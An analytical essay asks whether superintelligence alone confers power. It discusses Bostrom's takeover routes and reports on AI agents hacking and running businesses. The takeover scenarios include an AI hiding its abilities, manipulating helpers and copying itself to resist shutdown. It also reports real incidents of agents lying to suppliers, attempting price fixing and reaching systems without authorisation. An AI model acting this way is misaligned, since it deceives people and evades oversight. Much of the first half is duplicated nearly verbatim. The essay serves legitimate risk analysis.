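# Does Superior Intelligence Alone Lead to Real-World Power?

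## The claim and its terms

Intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and choosing means to ends, and it can be judged separately from a person's money, allies and offices. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the resistance of others. How far intelligence leads to power is an old question in psychology, history and political thought, and artificial intelligence has given it new weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes human-level AI as a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and considers what might lie beyond it. This is usually called superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many arguments about the danger of such a system move quickly from the premise that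 it would be much cleverer than people to the conclusion that it would come to dominate them, even if it began with very little.

That step is the sufficiency claim: a large enough advantage in intelligence leads to dominance even from a small starting position. Every version of the claim assumes at least a foothold, the minimum access to the world that an agent needs before its thinking can have any effect, such as a network connection or a person who listens.

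The sufficiency claim is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that intelligence helps, so that of two agents in the same position, the cleverer will on average do better. Hardly anyone denies this. The other is that intelligence combined with resources can dominate, so that a state or company with money, factories and a superintelligent system could overpower rivals who lack one. A person can accept both and still reject the sufficiency claim. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, comes close to that position in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, and doubts that a single AI would outthink the world. The distinction matters in practice because keeping a superintelligent system poor and isolated is a real defence if it needs resources in order to dominate, but only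 delays its rise to power if the sufficiency claim is true.

Critics mostly raise three objections to the claim. The first is that the smartest people rarely rule. The second is that power depends on coalitions, meaning groups that pool their power to prevail over others, and on materials that thinking alone can't produce. The third is that chaos, the exponential growth of tiny differences in some physical and social systems, sets a prediction horizon beyond which even an excellent forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

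### What counts as intelligence

Whether superior intelligence alone leads to real-world power depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. AI researchers most often cite the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a collection of expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

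When someone asked Patel what intelligence was, he described it roughly as the ability to get what you want. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under this definition, the claim that superior intelligence alone leads to power is nearly true by definition, since an agent with a vast ability to get what it wants will get what it wants. But then the claim gives no reason to think that a machine superb at mathematics and programming has that ability.

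Intelligence can instead mean something like abstract reasoning, the ability to manipulate concepts and "rotate shapes", as Patel puts it. Under this definition, the claim is empirical and may be false. Patel thinks the evidence is against it because the most powerful people are not the best abstract reasoners. He guesses, without offering data, that extreme power may correlate even more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height. He attributes power to authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate with someone.

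Legg and Hutter have a better answer to the Stalin example than the one-sentence version suggests, because their formal measure averages over starting positions. They describe an agent, written π, that exchanges signals with an environment, written μ. The environment sends back observations and rewards, and the expected total reward, V(π, μ), lies between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

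Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The agent's property and the people it can command are part of the environment. Stalin's score would therefore be his average result over an enormous number of situations, and in nearly all of them he would have no party or secret police. Legg and Hutter make the related point that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or number of offspring measured success.

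Averaging over environments rescues the definition but weakens the inference people want to draw from it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that when two agents with very different Legg–Hutter scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.70. Agent B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.60. A is the more intelligent agent, but it loses badly if they share the third environment. People and a future AI would meet in one particular environment, where people already hold nearly everything.

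A much higher score does not fully solve this problem. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. But that score is limited by how much reward each environment allows from the agent's starting position, which may be very little in some environments.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also questions the weights. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler ones more weight. This is a serious issue for the question of power, because a particular government in a particular year takes a long description and so gets almost no weight. Legg and Hutter also don't account for computation, and they accept that a machine can be intelligent even if it works from an infeasibly large table of precomputed answers. Wang (2019), whose definition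 *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares with theirs, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. That is closer to the situation of an agent with only a foothold.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This avoids the Stalin problem because it puts intelligence inside the agent. A brilliant planner is still brilliant in a locked cell, even if the best available plan may achieve little there. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with almost any final goal would have reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise those reasons. The thesis concerns what a superintelligence would try to do and leaves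 open how much it would achieve. Bostrom also writes that superintelligent agents could be extremely powerful, but he offers this as a reason for studying their motives and does not argue for it in that paper.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, moves even further from outcomes, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known to them in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet controls for prior knowledge and practice because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can get high performance at any given task without producing a system that copes with anything new. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, arguing that human intellect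 is specialised in the way the human body is. For example, people find near-optimal short routes between a handful of points on a map, but do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest route. He adds that people are also poorly suited to planning more than a few years ahead.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet's definition raises a different problem for the sufficiency claim, because it treats skill as only the output of intelligence, and winning elections or breaking into computers would take skill. A system could acquire such skills inefficiently, by absorbing an enormous amount of data, and so be dangerous without being very intelligent in his sense. A highly efficient learner with no chance to practise would not be a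 threat.

The term "superintelligence" can hide the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues reserve it for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. If the tasks include politics and fundraising, anyone who grants that such a system exists has already granted that it is better at politics than any party, which settles much of the argument. But they have not granted that it holds any office, and Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that such a system would not be omnipotent.

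### Absolute and relative returns

These definitions all leave open how much an agent's results improve as its intelligence rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, made an early attempt to separate intelligence from results in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). He starts from optimisation power, roughly how unlikely an outcome the agent manages to bring about, and divides it by the resources the agent used. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes a rival proposal from the economist Robin Hanson, who prefers a production function, a formula that gives the output on some task for each combination of inputs. One can then change a single input and see how the output changes.

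Suppose an agent with intelligence I and resources R achieves Y = f(I, R). Following Hanson's approach, we can define the returns to intelligence as the change in Y when I rises and R stays fixed.

Legg and Hutter use a game to show how much the returns to intelligence depend on the task. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player keeps both if he guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. Guessing at random earns 33 cents, so a little thought adds 17 cents a round and further thought adds nothing. If the coins are biased and land heads nine times in ten, a player who notices and guesses two earns 81 cents, while one who keeps guessing one earns 18. The gain from thinking is much larger in this case, but no player can average more than 81 cents.

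Someone who believes the sufficiency claim will say that the game is too closed, and that in the real world a clever enough player might find a way to see how the coins will land or persuade the owner to hand them over. I think the main disagreement about returns to intelligence is whether real situations have ceilings, as the coin game does, or only seem to because the players haven't thought of other options.

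## The claim and its terms

Intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and choosing means to ends, and one can judge it apart from its holder's money, allies and offices. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the resistance of others. How far intelligence leads to power is an old question in psychology, history and political thought, and artificial intelligence has made it more important. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe human-level AI as something many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach in the next decade, and ask what might lie beyond it. AI beyond that level is usually called superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many arguments about the danger of such a system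 include, with little discussion, the claim that it would come to dominate people because it would be so much cleverer, even if it began with very little.

The sufficiency claim is that a large enough advantage in intelligence leads to dominance even from a small starting position. Every version of the claim assumes the agent has at least a foothold, meaning the minimum access to the world it needs before its thinking can have any effect, such as a network connection or a person who listens.

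Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for the sufficiency claim. The first is that, of two agents in the same position, the more intelligent will on average do better, which hardly anyone denies. The second is that intelligence combined with resources can dominate, so that a state or company with money, factories and a superintelligent system could overpower rivals without such a system. A person can accept both and still reject the sufficiency claim. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, comes close to that position. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. Keeping a superintelligent system poor and isolated is a real defence if intelligence needs resources to dominate, but may only delay its rise to power if the sufficiency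 claim is true.

Critics of the claim mostly raise three objections. First, the smartest people rarely rule. Second, power depends on coalitions, meaning groups that pool their power to prevail over others, and on materials that thinking alone can't produce. Third, some systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in them grow exponentially. Past a certain point, called the prediction horizon, even an excellent forecaster of such a system does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

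### What counts as intelligence

Whether the sufficiency claim is true depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. AI researchers often cite the definition in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses a collection of expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Patel gave roughly this answer when someone asked him what intelligence was. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under that definition, the sufficiency claim is nearly true by definition, since an agent with a vast ability to get what it wants will get what it wants.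 But then the claim is no reason to think that a machine that excels at mathematics and programming has that ability.

Intelligence can instead mean something like abstract reasoning, the ability to manipulate concepts and "rotate shapes", as Patel puts it. Under this definition, the claim is empirical and may be false. Patel thinks the evidence is against it. He says the most powerful people do not have the most of this ability, and he suspects, without offering data, that extreme power may correlate with it even more weakly than with height. He attributes power to authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate with someone.

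Legg and Hutter have a better answer to the Stalin example than their one-sentence version suggests, because their formal measure averages over starting positions. They describe an agent, written π, that exchanges signals with an environment, written μ. The environment sends back observations and rewards, and the expected total reward, V(π, μ), lies between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

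Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The agent's possessions and the people it can command are part of the environment. Stalin's score would therefore be his average result over a huge number of situations, and in nearly all of them he has no party or secret police. Legg and Hutter similarly note that if survival or number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

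A Legg–Hutter score is a weighted average over environments, which weakens an inference people draw from it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states that when two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. But suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 0.70. Agent B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.60. A is more intelligent by this measure but loses badly if they both live in the third environment. People and a future AI would meet in one particular environment, where people already hold nearly everything.

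A much higher score does not fully solve this problem. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, gets the highest possible score. But this means only that it gets as much reward as each environment allows from its starting position, which in some environments may be very little.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. This weighting matters for the question of power because a particular government in a particular year takes a long description and so gets almost no weight. Legg and Hutter's definition also does not limit computation, so a machine could count as intelligent even if it worked from an unfeasibly large table of precomputed answers. *On the universal definition of intelligence*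 (2026) compares their definition with that of Wang (2019), who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition is closer to the situation of an agent that starts with limited access and resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This avoids the Stalin problem because it treats intelligence as a property of the agent. A brilliant planner in a locked cell still counts as intelligent, even if the best available plan would achieve little. The definition leaves open how much intelligence can achieve. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence does not settle this either, because it concerns what a superintelligence would try to do. He argues that agents with almost any final goal would have reason to pursue certain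 intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, and that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise those reasons. He also writes that superintelligent agents could be extremely powerful, but he offers this as a reason for studying their motives and does not argue for it at that point.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) moves even further from outcomes, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems begin with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet controls for prior knowledge and practice because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can achieve high performance at any given task without producing a system that can handle anything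 new. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, arguing that human intellect is specialised, as the human body is. He notes that people find near-optimal short routes between a handful of points on a map but do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest route. He also says people are bad at planning more than a few years ahead.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal to define intelligence as efficient learning, accepts that such learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it captures the whole intuitive notion. The definition raises a different problem for the sufficiency claim, because it treats skill as only the output of intelligence, and winning elections or breaking into computers takes skill. A system could acquire that skill inefficiently, by absorbing an enormous amount of data, and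 so be dangerous without being very intelligent in Chollet's sense. A very efficient learner with no chance to practise would not be a threat.

The definition of "superintelligence" can hide a similar difficulty. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. If politics and fundraising are among the tasks, anyone who grants that such a system exists has already granted that it is better at politics than any party, but not that it holds any office. Genewein and colleagues also write that such a system need not be omnipotent.

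### Absolute and relative returns

Under all these definitions, how much an agent's results improve as its intelligence rises has to be found by observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, made an early attempt to separate intelligence from results in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008). He starts with optimisation power, roughly how unlikely an outcome the agent manages to bring about, and divides it by the resources the agent used. His follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes a rival proposal from the economist Robin Hanson, who prefers a production function, a formula that gives the output on some task for each combination of inputs. One can then change a single input and see how the output changes.

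Hanson's approach yields a usable definition of the returns to intelligence. If an agent with intelligence I and resources R achieves Y = f(I, R), the returns to intelligence are the change in Y when I rises and R stays fixed.

A small game from Legg and Hutter shows how much these returns depend on the task. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player keeps both if he correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time and earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who guesses at random averages 33 cents, so a little thought is worth 17 cents a round, and further thought adds nothing. If the coins land heads nine times in ten, a player who notices and switches to guessing two averages 81 cents, while one who keeps guessing one averages 18. The returns are much higher in this case, but no player can average more than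 81 cents.

Someone who believes the sufficiency claim will reply that the game is too closed. In the real world, a clever enough player might find a way to predict how the coins will land, or persuade the coins' owner to hand them over. Much of the disagreement about returns to intelligence is about whether real situations have ceilings like this one, or only seem to because nobody has thought of a way past them.

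The measures so far, dollars earned and forecasts that come true, have been absolute. In a contest, what counts is the lead over a rival, and a tiny absolute gain can be decisive. Suppose that extra intelligence raises a player's chance of winning a single round from 50% to 51%. The player then wins a match of 101 rounds about 58% of the time, and a match of 10,001 rounds about 98% of the time. If the winner of the match takes the whole prize, a gain of one percentage point per round nearly guarantees the prize in the longer match. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses nonlinear returns like these, among other arguments, to answer critics who infer from the diminishing returns to computing power that AI will be weak.

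The example works only because the players are otherwise equal. Suppose instead that an agent's strength is its intelligence multiplied by its resources, and that the stronger side always wins. Against a rival with a hundred times the resources, the agent needs more than a hundred times the rival's intelligence. If strength grows only with the square root of intelligence, it needs more than ten thousand times as much. If strength levels off, as earnings do in the coin game, no amount of intelligence is enough. These formulas are very simplified, and nobody has a scale on which "a hundred times as intelligent" has a clear meaning. But they show that the sufficiency claim goes further than the observation that small edges can win contests, because it requires an edge in intelligence to make up for a very large deficit in everything else.

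The definition of returns holds resources fixed, but a clever agent can shrink a deficit by using the resources it has to get more. If its resources grow by 10% a month while its rival's grow by 2%, it closes a thousandfold gap in a little over seven and a half years. Most serious versions of the sufficiency claim rely on this kind of growth. They must also assume that the growth does not reach a limit too early and that the rival does not notice in time and stop it.

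### A person, a species and an AI

Evidence about intelligence and power among people covers only a narrow range of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ score only places someone relative to a larger group, whereas some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. People all have human brains, and they differ far more in wealth and office than in how well they think. A weak link between IQ and power is what one would expect among people, and it leaves open what a much larger gap in intelligence would do.

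Humans put chimpanzees in zoos, and *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* treats this as a precedent for what a more intelligent digital "species" might do to people. The essay also gives a reason to be cautious about this precedent. Much human power consists of controlling access to things, and that kind of power hardly existed until people created it. Early humans did not need a chimpanzee's permission or password for anything. As people restrict access to more of the world, it may become harder for a more intelligent species to gain the kind of power over people that humans gained over chimpanzees.

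An AI resembles neither case closely. Genewein and colleagues list ways it differs from a person: more computing power can make it faster, its operators can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience directly. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum builds on this. Thousands of nearly identical copies, each with a physicist's grasp of theory and a politician's feel for people, would not need to win over allies in the way one clever human does. That is a good answer to the remark that physicists do not run the world, but the copies would still need resources, because they run on computers that somebody normally owns and can switch off. A thousand copies run by a company would therefore combine intelligence with resources, whereas it would count in favour of the sufficiency claim if a system set the copies running by itself, on machines it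 had broken into or rented with its own earnings.

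## Proposed routes from thinking to power

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the fullest account of how a system might get from thinking on somebody else's computer to dominating the world. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants to seize power in a world where it has no equal, and asks how it could succeed. He points out that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of them.

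### Bostrom's six abilities

Intelligence amplification comes first. A system uses its skill at AI research, along with computing power, to improve its own design. The more intelligent system that results can then develop whatever abilities it still lacks. This assumes that a shortage of good thinking is the main thing holding back AI research, and that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. If chips or electricity are the constraint, the system needs to get more of them from whoever owns them.

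Strategizing means using forecasts and information about rivals to plan how to reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. As a route to power, it assumes that better planning greatly improves results. A forum post, *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, raises the possibility that it often doesn't. When there is too little information about an important decision, a vastly greater intelligence might find only an option with a 48% chance of success, where a person would find one with 45%.

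Social manipulation means using an understanding of people to get their help. The system might persuade a gatekeeper to connect it to the internet, or a government to adopt a policy. This works only if it can communicate with people who are able to provide that help.

Hacking lets a system use its knowledge of security flaws to steal money or computing power, or to take control of infrastructure. This works only if the system can reach the flaws and a computer controls what it is after. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) describes a classic scenario in which the system steals most of the world's computing hardware to run its own software, and so goes from being an excellent hacker to being one of the main things happening on Earth.

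Technology research turns scientific understanding into designs for weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft. Someone or something must then build them, which requires materials, equipment and time for testing. Economic productivity turns intellectual work into money, which buys hardware, services and influence. Earning money this way requires customers, a way to hold it, and a legal system that lets the holder keep it.

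Bostrom's amplification, research and productivity superpowers each require a system to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have each at a time. An agent that can out-produce everyone else combined is already close to dominant, so the difficult question is how a system that starts with little could acquire such an ability. Bostrom's answer is that one superpower can lead to the others. A system excellent at AI research could make itself good at politics, and one excellent at strategy could get human programmers to improve it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about the chapter, adds that hacking or ordinary earnings could pay for AI research, and that a very persuasive system could recruit human researchers.

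The number of routes is a strong point in favour of the sufficiency claim, because blocking one would not be enough to stop the system. But most of the exchanges along these routes depend on something that other people own or decide. A system that steals money still needs a seller, and the researchers it recruits need a laboratory. Having many routes supports the claim less if most of them face the same few obstacles.

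Bostrom also describes a scenario in which human programmers first build a system that can improve itself. It becomes better at AI design than they are, and its intelligence rises rapidly. It then hides its abilities while it gathers money, computers and helpers, and acts openly only once it no longer needs secrecy. Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any that a person can think of. It could therefore succeed at least as quickly as a plan invented by a human would suggest.

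One of Bostrom's examples is a scenario from Yudkowsky in which the system designs biological molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets one person to mix them, producing primitive machinery that builds better machinery. Bostrom notes that only the design work needs superhuman ability. Criminals trick or pay people every day. A human thought of this plan, so it sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but only if the plan would work. Nobody knows whether it would, because it depends on designs that succeed with very little trial and error in the laboratory.

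Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. The book's chapter on the resulting conflict is titled "We'd Lose", and its online resources describe trying to counter or contain such a system as dicey.

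Other writers start from similar premises but predict that the first state or large company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming superiority over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems would take over AI research, any lead over rivals would widen, and the leader would use its advantage to develop new weapons. Because states and large companies already have resources, the doctrine depends only on the weaker claim that intelligence combined with resources can dominate.

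### The foothold

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could start with very little access to the physical world. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he writes, and he argues that an ordinary screen would be enough if an accomplice was reading it. One pliable helper would probably be enough for the system to complete its secret preparations, after which it could build its own machinery.

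Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a similar point with the roles reversed. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to change in brightness. In *That Alien Message The Animation*, an adaptation that Arthur Frost wrote and Yudkowsky reviewed, the changes are a simple language lesson from five-dimensional aliens. The aliens are running humanity's universe as a simulation and are less intelligent than the humans inside it. The humans spend millions of subjective years studying the aliens' messages and technology. They exploit flaws in alien systems to make self-replicating machines, and escape.

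The story is persuasive about how little contact a clever, fast-thinking group might need, but it gives its heroes some large advantages. They have a whole civilisation and ages to think, and the aliens' equipment happens to have flaws that let them make physical things. An AI might have the first advantage if it could run many fast copies, though the owner of the computers could notice the electricity use.

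*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives more ordinary examples. An AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people, much as some crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. One language model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back.

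These examples show that text on a screen can get people to act, but they are weaker evidence of what a system could do with those people. The crime bosses had built their organisations before they went to prison, and their subordinates had reasons to keep obeying. The crowd at the parade could not have given anyone much power. Still, developers now routinely give AI agents internet access, email accounts and the ability to run code, so getting a minimal foothold is no longer much of an obstacle, and the steps after that are harder. Of the six abilities, hacking and earning money depend least on other people's consent and have been measured most directly.

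### Breaking into computers

Hacking is the most promising route to power for an agent without allies or money, because an attacker who finds a security flaw doesn't have to persuade anyone that he has a right to enter the system.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert well over a working day. In March 2026 it reported that, with a limit of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. Raising the limit tenfold improved results by up to 59%.

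These figures are a rare direct measurement of something like the returns to intelligence, because the test held the token budget fixed while the models improved. Over this range, better models made far more difference than a larger budget. But the test doesn't isolate reasoning ability, because newer models have also had more training in security work.

No model had finished the attack at that point. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the larger budget and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

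| Model | Complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar results. But the jump from no complete runs to several illustrates how a modest gain can matter in a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

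The test was easier than a real attack because no defenders watched the simulated network, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave each model its target and starting access. The institute said that the results therefore could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached real organisations' systems without authorisation during security evaluations.

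### Earning money

Earning money depends on customers choosing to pay, but it does not require anyone to accept the earner as a leader. Several trials have put AI agents in charge of small businesses.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench* in 2025. It simulates a vending machine business in which an agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and has to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, against $844 for a person doing the same task, but its worst run ended at $476. In some runs the agent misunderstood a delivery and never recovered. In one, it decided that the daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

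Later models did much better. In a harder version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,017 in February 2026, ahead of the previous best of $5,478 from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers, promised refunds it never paid and tried to fix prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance.

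Turning $500 into $8,017 is a sixteenfold gain, but the agent can't keep repeating it in the same business, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. If it could repeat the gain every year, it would have more than a trillion dollars in under eight years, and this kind of arithmetic makes the economic route look so dangerous. Andon Labs estimated that good play would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, so a cleverer agent could earn much more but would still reach a ceiling, as in the coin game. To grow beyond it, the agent would need new products and locations, and so new agreements with landlords, banks and suppliers.

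Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, and for a while told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who talked it into giving discounts.

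In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and a second AI agent acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became much less common. The agents were still easy to mislead, and were ready to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone told them that American law forbids such contracts. The AI running a similar shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 after journalists persuaded it to give things away, including a PlayStation 5.

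These trials mostly tested models from 2025, and the rapid improvement in the simulation suggests that later models may not make the same mistakes. Even with better models, the trials would be limited evidence for the sufficiency claim, because Anthropic supplied the capital and premises for the office shop and workers at Andon Labs stocked its shelves. A system acting without permission would have to find substitutes for all of this.

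An AI might need less help to gain power by trading on financial markets. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* worries that an AI could trade well enough to gather trillions of dollars, a significant share of the world's wealth. Another replies that the world would permanently close its stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance by one trader. That is probably too confident, because the trader might hide behind many accounts, and many people value the exchanges. But the reply does suggest a real weakness in this route, since money gives power only while other people honour it.

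### Points at which people could intervene

If a system has to gather money, computers and helpers before it can dominate, people may be able to stop it along the way. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the checkpoints for intervention argument and reconstruct it in three premises from remarks in the popular press and books.

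1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing through several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, the development of a fully automated economy, the decision to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

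The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making good decisions. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts this most briefly, saying that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would try to preserve humanity as we preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and we are far from having one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues report that he has since expressed concern about AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

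In reply, Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the checkpoints that come after it exists. They find the later checkpoints unpromising because a superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds people at planning, persuasion and technical work. They think it would probably find resources without human help, for instance by trading or by breaking into financial and military networks. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could prepare by copying itself to many places or by embedding itself so deeply in power grids and communications that switching it off would do great damage.

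They regard the earlier checkpoint as more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little about how their models work internally. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company took part.

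This reply works against Schmidt's version, which assumes that people would notice in time, but less well against Richards's. Swoboda and colleagues derive the system's abilities from the definition of superintelligence, then infer that it would probably obtain what it needs. But a system far better than people at hacking might still find no flaw it can reach in a particular weapons system, and one far better at trading might still be unable to buy a chip factory without anyone asking questions. The inference that such abilities would be enough is the sufficiency claim itself, so the reply can't also be evidence for it.

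The checkpoint argument has a similar gap, because several checkpoints are much safer than one only if they fail independently. If five independent checkpoints each have a 50% chance of stopping the system, it gets past all of them about 3% of the time. If the same deception would defeat either all five or none, for instance by convincing everyone that the system is harmless, its chance of getting through stays at 50%. In Bostrom's account, the system prepares in secret to cause this kind of shared failure.

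### Getting in and staying in

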